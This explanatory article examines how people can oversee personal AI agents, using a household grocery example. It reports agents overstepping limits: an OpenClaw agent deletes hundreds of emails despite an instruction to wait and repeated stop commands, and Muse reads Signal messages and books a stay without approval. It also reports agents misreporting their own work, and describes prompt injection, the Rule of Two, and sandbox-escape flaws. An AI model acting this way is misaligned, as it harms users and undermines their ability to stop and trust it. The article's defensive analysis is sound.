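| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Any recorded action, if the user looks for it | Whatever the user doesn't read |
| Periodic summary | Trends, such as rising spending | Details that it omits or misreports |
| Alert on exceptions | Sudden changes, such as a new shop or a doubled price | Slow changes, and routine orders that have become wrong |
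| Random sample | Faults that persist | Most one-off errors |
| Undo period | Errors the user notices in time | Errors the user notices late |
| Expiring permission | Instructions that are out of date | Errors between renewals |

An activity log contains the most information, so few people will read it. In the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions. Condensing several steps into one line shortened the list but could hide errors.

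Engineers usually design such records for debugging. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract it. If Maya's agent joins the $79 delivery scheme, the entry should include the instruction that led to the purchase and the last day for a refund. The log shouldn't record everything, because copies of her messages would expose her friends' private affairs to anyone who can open it.

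Maya may learn more from a list of what is true now than from a log of the agent's steps. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes replacing that history with a live, editable view of the verified state of the user's apps. After a year, the log might have thousands of entries, but a page listing her current subscriptions, recurring orders and upcoming payments would probably fit on one screen. She would see the lunches on that page every time she opened it.

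Alerts save her from looking at all, as long as they are rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that approval fatigue can make a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person less safe than one that refers five. The argument is based on a model, not a test with people, but it is consistent with Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

If Maya hears nothing for two months, she also can't tell whether nothing unusual has happened or the alerts have stopped working. Bainbridge raised this problem when she asked who would notice that an alarm system had failed. A short monthly message confirming that the checks ran would help. The harder problem is that most alerts compare an order with earlier ones. Five packed lunches match the previous 20 orders, so no alert goes out even if the order is no longer right.

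A random sample doesn't depend on an order looking unusual, but Maya still needs enough information to judge each order she checks. She should see the basket beside her original instruction, with a specific question such as "Does anyone still take a packed lunch?" She should also check the first two or three orders after any change, such as a new instruction, a new shop or an update to the model, when new faults are most likely to begin.

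A company might consider planting fake errors to keep people alert, as airport security does with images of weapons. Bainbridge opposed artificially raising the failure rate because she thought operators would stop trusting the system. Her objection seems even stronger for a household, where nobody has agreed to be tested and an invented $300 charge could cause alarm.

An undo period rarely helps Maya if she looks at only one order in ten, because Friday's cancellation deadline will usually pass before she sees a mistake. Mistakes also become harder to undo as orders accumulate, since cancelling this week's lunches doesn't refund the previous nine orders. For some tasks, the agent can lengthen the undo period by preparing an order early and submitting it just before the shop's deadline.

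Permissions that expire work best for the lunches, because Maya must renew the instruction even if nothing seems wrong. If her permission lasts for 13 weekly orders and a fault is equally likely to begin at any of them, the fault affects seven orders on average, and at most 13, before she reviews it. She might still renew by reflex, as people do with other prompts, so the renewal request should list what she is renewing and what has changed. For example, it could show that the order still includes five lunches a week and that its average cost has risen by $14 since spring.

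Stopping a task because nobody answered may do more harm than the error that expiry would have prevented. An unwanted magazine subscription should lapse if Maya doesn't reply, but a repeat order for her father's medicine should continue while the agent tries to reach her or someone else in the family.

### When the agent reports on its own work

Most users would rather read a weekly summary than a log. The agent is the obvious choice to write it, but a summary by the same model can repeat the mistakes users need to find. If the agent took "basil" to mean dried basil when Maya wanted fresh, it may report only that it bought the basil, and she will have no reason to check the basket.

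An agent can also report actions it never took, or took differently. Such reports made up 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, the fourth most common of their 23 categories. In one case, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files when it had missed one. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time. The developers in that study seldom watched agents work and relied mostly on reviewing the results. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) argues that researchers have studied how people read agents' reports without first establishing what the reports contain.

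As with approval prompts, the facts should come from somewhere other than the agent. Ordinary software can add up the shop's receipts, compare the total with Maya's limit and list every product that is new this month. The model can then summarise the results, with each figure linked to its receipt. Mittal and colleagues suggest screenshots or short replays of what the agent did, which are harder to get wrong than a description. These would show Maya which basil the agent bought, but she would still have to notice that it was the wrong kind. A second model could compare the basket with her instruction, but it might misread "basil" in the same way.

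At least one record should reach Maya without passing through the agent. Order confirmations normally serve this purpose, but an agent that tidies her inbox may archive them before she sees them. A text message from her bank after each payment avoids the problem.

### Losing skill and losing track

A user who hasn't done a task for a year may no longer be able to tell good work from bad. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. They cite research linking long use of automated systems to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and more difficulty recognising abnormalities. They also mention early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models, but this doesn't show that those people write or judge essays worse. The paper is a position paper written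 to persuade developers to act, so it gathers evidence for one side.

Dissanayake and colleagues found more mixed results. Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter, since the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. But people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding errors than people who seldom did. The study compared people at only one moment, so it can't rule out a gradual loss of skill. One participant in the researchers' earlier interviews said that their own coding skills were "getting rusty".

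For household tasks, some loss of skill is harmless. Maes didn't want to know how to repair her car, and Maya doesn't need to stay good at filling in checkout forms. It would be worse for her to lose track of what food costs, which subscriptions she pays for and whose messages are waiting for an answer. Bainbridge distinguished this knowledge of the current situation from skill. Plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Maya would need similar knowledge if a shop blocked her agent, or if she had to dispute a bill she had never seen. She also needs it to check the agent, because she won't recognise an overpriced carton of milk if she hasn't looked at prices for months.

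An agent can also improve this kind of knowledge. Gemini Spark checks for new subscription fees, so people learn about charges on statements that many of them would never have opened. Someone who used to follow their finances closely may lose track after delegating them, while someone who ignored them may end up better informed. The studies here cover programming and other skilled work, so they don't show which effect is more common at home.

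Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. Maya could similarly do the grocery order herself every two or three months. She would see the current prices and the empty lunchbox shelf, and the agent would get a new set of choices that she had made herself. This would take an evening of the work she wanted to be rid of, so the practice makes more sense for bills, insurance and medicines than for groceries. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate the people who supervise agents. A couple can also take turns, so that both know what the agent is paying for.

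## What limits the damage when an agent errs or is deceived?

Regular checks limit how long a mistake can last, but an agent can do a lot of harm in a few minutes. In February 2026, Summer Yue gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She told the agent to wait for her approval before acting, but it deleted messages from her inbox anyway.

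### The instruction that vanished

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted Yue's account on his blog. She had asked the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the instruction worked for weeks on a test inbox where little was at stake. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary because the whole exceeds what the model can read at once. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

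Her screenshot shows that she asked at 6:00 pm what was going on. Over the next three minutes she told the agent not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals. It kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she rushed to the Mac mini in her home that was running it.

TechBriefly reported that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, and *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's list of AI incidents, also puts the number in the hundreds. Axios later wrote that the agent had deleted files from Yue's Mac, but her own posts mention only email. One of the agent's commands refers to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to restore the emails.

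404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". If so, these products make that mistake more likely by encouraging people to give instructions in ordinary sentences. Her weeks of testing couldn't have revealed the fault, since the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Starting an agent on a small task is still good practice, but success on that task doesn't show how the agent will behave with a much larger inbox.

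"Don't action until I tell you to" was a sentence in the text the model reads. The harness can drop such a sentence, and the model can misread it or give it too little weight. A limit enforced outside the model still works in these cases. If Yue had given the agent permission to read her mail but not to change it, the mail service would have refused every deletion. Maya likewise needs both her instruction to "keep it under $180" and a payment card that declines anything above $180. The instruction helps the agent plan a basket that fits, and the card prevents overspending if the planning fails.

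### When a stranger writes the instructions

Besides losing a user's instruction, as Yue's agent did, an agent can pick up one the user never gave, which is called prompt injection. The model receives Maya's request, her preference profile and the contents of her email as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which sentences carry her authority. Developers can label outside content as untrusted and train models to disregard commands in it. That stops many attempts, but an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once.

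A stranger's email could lead Maya's agent to collect her private messages and send them to an address she doesn't know. The stranger would need no password, because the agent already has access. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all language models. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in *Agentic AI and Security*, said, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

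An injection is especially dangerous when the agent reads content from strangers, holds private data, and can send or change things. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three limits the harm. An agent without private data has little to leak. If it reads only what its user wrote, no stranger can deceive it. If it can't send or change anything, the worst it can do is mislead its user. Most personal agents have all three, because people want an agent that reads their mail and acts on it.

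The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry guide, lists faulty instructions, injected text and mistakes that compound over many steps as problems that can lead an agent to act outside its intended scope. A good limit reduces the damage from all three. If the mail service had capped deletions at 20 a day, Yue would have lost 20 messages whether the agent had forgotten her instruction or followed a spammer's.

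### Two properties out of three

Meta's Rule of Two applies this reasoning to the design of agents. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

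A new session starts with none of the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in a single session, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary email assistant that receives a malicious spam message. Removing any one property breaks the attack, but each choice makes the assistant less useful. For Maya, the options would look like this:

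| Property removed | How the assistant works | What Maya gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted input | It reads mail only from senders she trusts | Help with mail from strangers, such as a new dentist |
| B: private data | It answers mail at a separate address, without her inbox or calendar | Replies that depend on past messages or on when she is free |
| C: free action | It drafts replies, but sends them only to trusted people or after she approves | Replies to new people while she is busy or asleep |

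The last option would probably suit her best, since the assistant can still read and summarise everything. None of the options is fully secure. A trusted friend can unknowingly forward a malicious message, and an injection can put false information into a summary even if the assistant can't send anything. Meta also concedes that a design can follow the rule and still fail because the user blindly confirms a warning, a real danger given how people treat frequent approval prompts.

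An agent can also change its properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts on the open internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens private systems. Maya's agent could compare prices on unfamiliar sites, go offline, and then read her calendar to choose a delivery slot. A new session could place the order if it received only a product number and a time, because those leave almost no room for a hidden instruction.

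The rule is hardest to apply to work that nobody watches. Meta admits that asking a person to approve background processes would be disruptive or ineffective, and it is studying whether other AI agents could approve them instead. The agent that places Maya's Thursday order can still comply if it reads only product data from her usual shop and leaves out the reviews, which strangers write, but an assistant that answers all her mail overnight can't comply.

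The rule also might not have saved Yue's inbox. An assistant that reads only trusted mail has properties B and C, so it complies with the rule, but it could still delete everything by mistake. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' own errors or excessive privileges.

### How Muse contains its agent

Muse, which Meta launched ten months after publishing the rule, can have all three properties at once, so its safety depends on what surrounds the model. On launch day, Meta's engineering vice president Tarek Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, set out to explain how far users "can trust it in practice". If Maya used Muse for her groceries, an order would go through these steps:

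1. Muse works in a virtual machine that belongs to Maya alone. The harness runs in an isolated cell inside it, and her passwords sit in a separate store outside that cell.
2. When Muse wants to contact the shop, the request goes to Sentinel, which runs on the same machine and looks for a permission that covers it.
3. If it finds none, Sentinel asks Maya. The request doesn't pass through the model for approval, so a deceived model can't say yes on her behalf.
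4. Sentinel adds the real login details as the request leaves the machine. The model never sees them.
5. Link, a payment service from the company Stripe, issues a card number that works only once, which keeps Maya's real card details hidden.

SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) quotes Sheasha saying that the agent "can't override" Sentinel. Muse's design resembles independent advice from Willison, who recommended in August that people run unattended coding agents in an isolated environment, restrict their network access, monitor them, and keep passwords away from them.

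These parts protect against different things. The virtual machine mainly protects other users and Meta from Maya's agent. Hiding her password prevents theft but not misuse, because a deceived agent can still ask to send an email from her account. A one-time card number is useless to a thief after the purchase, but the purchase itself may be a mistake. Much therefore depends on how narrow the permissions are. Permission to send any email would cover a malicious message, while permission to reply to the school this week would not.

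The design also requires users to trust Meta not to look inside their virtual machines. Company policy forbids staff from doing so, but David Singleton, a Meta vice president, acknowledged that they technically could, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta plans to release a version later this year that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. That would keep Meta out, but it wouldn't stop an agent inside the machine from misusing its permissions.

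### What employees and outside researchers found

Before Muse's public launch, its virtual machines had flaws that could let an agent break out and reach Meta's systems or other users' machines, as Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*. According to an anonymous Meta source and internal documents, at least one flaw could have exposed sensitive company databases to an ordinary Muse user. Meta began urgent repairs on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch. An internal post described the effort as lasting a "handful of weeks and weekends", which suggests that some of it continued after the launch.

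The source complained of "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. This is one person's account of colleagues' opinions, and Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch isn't unusual. Meta told the same outlet that it had strengthened Muse through internal testing, simulated attacks and payments to people who report flaws, according to Infobae's *Meta corrigió vulnerabilidades halladas en su agente Muse con parches urgentes* (2026). Meta evidently takes the possibility of an escape from the virtual machine seriously, since it offers its highest listed reward, $300,000, for finding one.

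Two weeks after the launch, the security researcher Patrick Wardle found a way around the cloud protections. Malicious software already running on a Mac could take over the owner's Muse session through Meta's desktop app (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). Wardle used a compromised session to find the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day and pointed out that the attacker first needed access to the computer. Wardle replied that a scammer could trick someone into providing it. The flaw didn't defeat the virtual machine or Sentinel, but an attacker who controls the user's app may not need to, because they can use permissions the user has already given.

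Another outside researcher reported a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including emails and files. Meta initially rated it third on a five-level severity scale and added a clearer warning to the app, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. These reports describe possible attacks, not attacks on real customers, and they show that Meta fixes some flaws quickly. But people who connect a bank account rely on Meta to keep finding flaws before criminals do.

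Default permissions are a less technical problem that may matter to more users. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, draws on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she hadn't connected to Muse. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read Android notifications, which can contain the text of incoming messages.

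Reuters reproduced the result with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On an Android phone and an Apple laptop, Muse read Signal messages with permissions it had received during setup, bypassing Meta's own tool for connecting apps. An iPhone blocked the same requests. Meta responded that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. But someone who lets an app see notifications may not realise that this lets an agent read private conversations. If Maya checks a list of connected apps and doesn't see Signal, she could wrongly conclude that Muse can't read her Signal messages. Apple has since blocked this access on its laptops.

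Other employees reported messages containing bank balances that weren't theirs. Meta said the model had invented many of these messages and that the company had already dealt with the problem. Reuters couldn't establish whether any were real. A real balance would be more serious than an invented one because it would mean that the isolation between users had failed. One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, although Meta promises that Muse checks before making a purchase. If the report is accurate, either no request for approval appeared or an earlier permission covered more than the employee realised.

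### Declaring the limits in advance

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, responded to the findings by asking for a standard way for apps to mark themselves as off-limits to agents, enforced by the operating system. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, address the same problem with applications that declare in advance what their own agents may do.

In their proposal, each application has a specification that lists its agents, tools, data sources and the points where a person must give approval. The specification also contains a "behavioral envelope", which sets out everything the application may do while it runs. Software outside the agents enforces the envelope. One part, the agent mesh, checks each relevant exchange between the components, and another, the orchestrator, controls changes to the application itself, such as adding a new tool.

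A grocery application for Maya might declare that it can search one shop's catalogue, read her past orders and her calendar, fill a basket, and pay up to $180 a week, with a checkpoint for anything above that amount. It wouldn't declare access to notifications, so the mesh would block any attempt to read them. According to Columbus, Muse can write its own connections to new services. An agent under an envelope could do that only if the specification allowed it.

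Maya, or an independent reviewer, could examine the limits before she installs anything, whereas Muse's limits depend partly on permissions she has accumulated over months. But the more general an agent is, the harder it is to declare useful limits for it. A specification that lets an agent visit any website and send any email permits most of what an attacker would want. Declared limits therefore suit an agent with one job better than one meant to do everything. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype of selected parts of the idea. It shows that software can enforce an envelope, but it doesn't show that people can write or understand a good one.

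### Permitted and still wrong

Suppose Maya's agent orders $170 of groceries from her usual shop, on the right day, with a valid card. But the family is eating at a wedding on Saturday, so half the food will spoil. Maya doesn't want this order, but Sentinel or an envelope would let it through because each checks whether she has authorised an action, and she has.

Reuters found similar cases in Meta's internal posts, in which employees lost money because Muse made up prices for products they bought. Permission to buy doesn't make the agent's information correct. Developers can catch some of these mistakes with ordinary software, which can compare the price at checkout with the price the agent gave Maya, or look up a product's allergens before the agent pays. Such software can't catch a condolence message sent to the right person in the wrong tone, because no database records the right tone.

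### Caps and a stop button for silent work

Yue could try to intervene because she saw the agent's messages as it worked. If it had run silently overnight, she would not have found out until morning. An agent that runs unattended needs limits that stop the damage without a person stepping in.

A spending cap is the simplest example, but it has to cover a period as well as a single order. An agent that mistakes a successful payment for a failed one might place the same $180 order three times, and each would pass a cap of $180 per order. A cap of $180 per week would block the second and third. If Maya checks every tenth week, the agent can still spend up to $10 \times 180 = 1{,}800$ dollars before she looks, so she may want a monthly cap as well.

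Caps can also reduce how often an agent needs to ask its user questions. Under Horvitz's rule, an agent can act with less certainty about its user's wishes when a mistake would do less harm. If asking Maya counts as a loss of 2 and an unlimited purchase could lose her 200, the agent has to be 99% sure of her wishes before it orders without asking. A cap that reduces the greatest loss to 40 lowers this to 95%.

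Caps can limit actions as well as spending. An email assistant could have a daily limit on deletions and on messages to new recipients, and could be allowed to move mail to the trash but not empty it. Any cap above zero would still allow a single mistake that does serious harm, such as sending a medical record to the wrong person, so the agent should always ask before taking an action with that risk.

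Maya also needs a stop control that doesn't depend on the model. Yue typed her commands into a chat, and the screenshot doesn't show whether the model read them and carried on or the harness held them back. A stop button should work in either case. When Maya presses it, the harness should end the run and refuse further tool calls, and the system that holds her passwords should cut off the agent's access. The button has to work from her phone, since she will often be away from home when something goes wrong. It also has to stop scheduled runs, or the agent will start again next Thursday.

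Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause problems. If the agent has cancelled Maya's flight but not yet booked the replacement, she has no flight. The app should therefore list what the agent finished, what it left incomplete and what she can still undo, using records from the airline or shop instead of the agent's own report.

Maya should have a second way to stop the agent in case the company's app fails. Muse users can disconnect a service, and many email providers let people withdraw an outside app's access in the provider's own settings. A bank can freeze a card. None of these depends on the agent, but Maya has to know where to find them before she needs them. She can try the stop button in the first week, while the agent is filling a shopping basket she doesn't mind losing.

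## Whose interests does the agent serve, and who answers for its actions?

A spending cap stops Maya's agent from paying more than $180 for groceries, but she won't learn from it that another shop had the same basket for $10 less. The agent may have missed the cheaper shop by accident, just as a generated page can leave out the cheapest milk. Or it may have chosen the more expensive shop because that shop pays the company behind the agent.

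Clients of insurance brokers take a similar risk because the broker knows more than they do and may earn more from some policies than from others. But a client can ask what else is available, and if the broker falsely says "nothing", someone might discover the lie. When an agent orders silently, Maya sees a correct price and food she likes, so she has no reason to complain. The agent may then record her acceptance as a sign that she prefers that shop.

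### Who pays for a free agent?

Muse is expensive to run but free for most users, so Meta needs someone else to pay. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in October that businesses would pay a fee on purchases Muse arranges, and that users would need a subscription for the most advanced models or heavier use, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. Shopping is already the most common use of Muse. Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per person than Meta's other apps, which bring in several hundred dollars a year from the average American user. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* reports that he also said Meta would start making money from Muse "somewhat sooner" than it normally does with a new product.

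Meta's fee could steer Maya's order to a more expensive shop. Suppose the rate is 3%, a figure invented for this example. Meta earns $5.10 from a $170 order at a shop that pays the fee, and nothing from a $160 order for the same food at a shop that doesn't. Choosing the first shop costs Maya an extra $10 every week and earns Meta about half that. If both shops pay 3%, the more expensive order earns Meta only 30 cents more, so Meta has little reason to favour it. A fee does most harm when some shops pay it and others don't, or when shops can offer a higher rate to get more orders.

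Investors' hopes give Meta some reason to raise the rate. The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* reports that Citi analysts forecast Muse could bring in $27 billion a year by 2030, while a Deutsche Bank analyst gave a range of $2.4 billion to $36 billion. To earn Citi's figure from a 3% fee alone, Meta would need people to buy $900 billion of goods through Muse each year, about three-quarters of what Americans spent in online shops in 2024. It would probably need a higher rate, a lot of subscribers, or both.

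None of this shows that Muse favours shops that pay, and in October the fee was still a plan. OpenAI and Anthropic charge users for Dots and Claude Duet, so they need money from shops less, though a company can charge both users and shops.

Advertising is the other obvious source of income, since it pays for nearly everything else Meta does. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports Meta's statement that there is no advertising inside Muse. Meta also promises not to share users' conversations or the data in their virtual machines with its advertising systems. But Meta conceded that shopping through Muse could "indirectly" influence the ads people see, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* quotes Meta's explanation that Muse's browsing "will appear as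 your activity". Many shops report visitors' activity to Meta so that they can show those visitors ads later. If Maya's agent compares prams at such a shop for a friend's gift, she may well see pram ads on Instagram, even if Meta has kept its promise about her conversations.

The promise is also only a policy, and Muse's users depend on Meta to keep it. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's chats with its older assistant, Meta AI, for advertising. Fortune (2025) called this the first large-scale step towards making AI chats part of Meta's core ad business. Meta claimed at the time that the assistant had more than a billion monthly users. Muse's users have a better promise than Meta AI's users now have.

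### What agents pick from a shelf

An agent can choose badly for Maya even if nobody pays its maker. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI models shop in a mock online store. The researchers randomly varied each product's position on the page, its price, its rating and reviews, and whether it had a "sponsored" tag or the store's endorsement. Because positions and tags were assigned at random, any consistent difference in sales between them had to come from the position or tag itself.

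Every model preferred products in the top row, but the preferred column varied by model. The models were less likely to choose a product tagged as sponsored and more likely to choose one that the store endorsed. They also favored lower prices and higher ratings, some far more strongly than others, so two agents with the same instructions could buy different things. When the researchers had another AI model slightly change a product's description to appeal to the buying agents, some products gained a substantial share of sales.

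The bias against sponsored products is only mildly reassuring. It protects Maya from advertisements that the shop labels, but a shop could avoid it by selling its endorsements instead. The experiment also did not cover payments to the agent's maker, which no tag on the shop's page would reveal.

Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market with 100 AI agents acting for customers and 300 acting for businesses. The customer agents looked for restaurant meals or home improvements, exchanged messages with the business agents, and accepted an offer. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search gave them a short list of suitable businesses, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models tended to accept the first reasonable offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

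Some of the models were also easy to cheat. Malicious businesses used prompt injection to redirect all the payments to themselves with GPT-4o and two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. These are 2025 models, and the effects have probably changed in size since, but developers shouldn't assume the effects have disappeared.

Simple software can remove much of the advantage. The harness can wait until several offers have arrived, then shuffle them before passing them to the model. The model may still tend to pick the first offer, but every shop is equally likely to be first, and none can buy the position. The harness can also run the model twice with the products in a different order. If the model picks a different product the second time, the order affected its choice, and Maya should see both products.

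### What disclosure can and can't fix

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to make the adviser declare it. Maya's order could include the note "Hill Market pays us 3% of this sale. We compared three shops and couldn't check Amazon." Such incomplete comparisons already happen. HotNews describes a test by The Verge in which Muse couldn't find out whether Amazon was cheaper and recommended a shop that didn't deliver to the journalist's address.

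The line wouldn't tell Maya whether the fee had changed the choice. She would need to see what the agent would have bought without the fee, and she can't rerun every order. People are also bad at correcting for a bias they know about. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and they exaggerated even more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers lowered their estimates a little, but not enough, and ended up worse off than without the disclosure.

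A company also can't disclose a bias it hasn't noticed, such as a preference for the top row. An outside tester could find both kinds of bias by giving an agent hundreds of identical orders and swapping which shop pays the fee. If the agent's choice changes with the fee, Maya can tell that the fee influences it without reading the small print. To pass such a test, a company could charge all shops the same rate and keep the list of paying shops out of everything the model reads.

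The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices already require a company that answers a consumer's search to clearly disclose any payment for a higher ranking. Lawmakers wrote that rule with lists of results in mind, so it is unclear whether it covers an agent that shows no list and simply buys the top result. An agent that hid a payment for a higher ranking could also break the broader ban on misleading consumers.

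### Shops that refuse and shops that cooperate

Maya's agent can only compare shops that allow it access. On 20 September, Amazon began showing Muse users a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating its conditions of use. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would visit the store, that the agent doesn't identify itself, and that it seems to capture and store customers' passwords. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said such services should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", and compared them to food delivery apps, which normally need the restaurant's agreement.

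Meta had already said that Muse can use a password without seeing it. This addresses only part of Amazon's complaint about passwords, because Amazon also objects to Meta storing them. Meta didn't respond when several news outlets asked about the block.

Amazon's complaint about identification is fair, because a shop that can't tell a customer's agent from a thief with a stolen password will have trouble protecting either the customer or itself. Websites normally recognise a program by its user agent, a label the program sends when it requests a page. Search Engine Journal found that Amazon refuses 99 programs by name in its instructions to visiting programs, but Meta has published no name for Muse, so Amazon can't add it to the list. An agent's maker might prefer to leave the label off, because a shop that recognises an agent can turn it away or show it higher prices.

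Amazon has a financial motive too. It earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*, and advertisers pay because people look at its pages. Perplexity, an AI company that Amazon is suing, said in a statement that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon also has its own shopping agents, including Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites. Buy for Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out, so Amazon is asking Meta to do roughly what it does itself. But if shoppers can only use Amazon's agent on Amazon, they have to trust an agent owned by the store they are buying from.

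The dispute may end in a contract. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said he was "very hopeful" of eventually reaching a fair deal with agent makers, according to Hindustan Times. A deal that included payments would give Maya access to more shops, but it could also give her agent another reason to favor some of them.

Restaurants have a different problem, because they lose tables when agents flood the booking system. Resy, an American booking platform, doesn't allow unapproved agents and has locked out users whose agents kept checking for tables. Hindustan Times cites a CNN report that one New York investor lost his access after Instinct checked Resy "hundreds of times every hour of the day" for him. Resy penalized him for what the agent did, though he had presumably asked for a table and left the rest to it. Instinct has since won over some booking companies by agreeing to stop its agents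 from reserving many tables and cancelling all but one. This seems better than a ban, since it limits the harm to restaurants and other diners while leaving the agent useful.

HotNews, citing Axios, reports that Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have started to restrict agents' access to customers' accounts. After some customers gave their agents their login details, the banks noticed activity that looked suspicious. Some agents appeared to exceed their instructions, and a bank can't easily tell whether a customer asked for a payment or the agent misunderstood. The banks' caution makes sense, since a payment can be harder to reverse than a grocery order. They could still offer agents read-only access to balances, which would cover much of what people want from an agent that tracks their spending.

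Other companies see agents as a new source of customers. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, is making it easier for Instinct and Muse to buy from its merchants, and Meta is working with Walmart, Instacart and the travel site Expedia. Shopify earns money mainly from its merchants' subscriptions and payments, so it benefits from a sale no matter who brings the customer. Walmart sells advertising on its site and still works with Meta, so advertising income alone can't explain why Amazon refuses.

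### Amazon against Perplexity

The main American court case on these questions concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's store in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned her order on 4 August.

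The decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* depended on who "accesses" a website when an agent visits it. Smith (2026), writing for three judges, held that the user does, with the agent as a tool. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity and receives instructions on where to click, but on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's computers never contacted Amazon's directly. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law might make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity access the site.

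The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two laws, given the facts so far. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its assistant does, and noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. On 10 September, the court refused to reconsider the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

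Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. On 1 December a federal judge dismissed parts of the complaint but allowed Amazon to proceed with its still unproven claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

Muse may be easier to challenge in court than Comet. Its browser runs on a virtual machine in Meta's data centre, so a computer that Meta operates does contact Amazon's. Meta could reply that the machine runs only on its user's behalf, much like a computer she rents. No court has ruled on that argument, and the August decision doesn't settle it.

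Amazon's message to Muse users relies on its conditions of use, which bind the shopper and not Meta. If Maya sends an agent to a shop that forbids agents, she breaks the agreement, even if she has never read it. A well-designed agent would tell her that the shop forbids agents before it logs in.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase?

According to The Week, a Meta employee complained that Muse had "accidentally rolled me into a premium insurance plan" for a dog, at $888 a month instead of $200. Whether someone in that position has to pay depends first on whether there is a contract.

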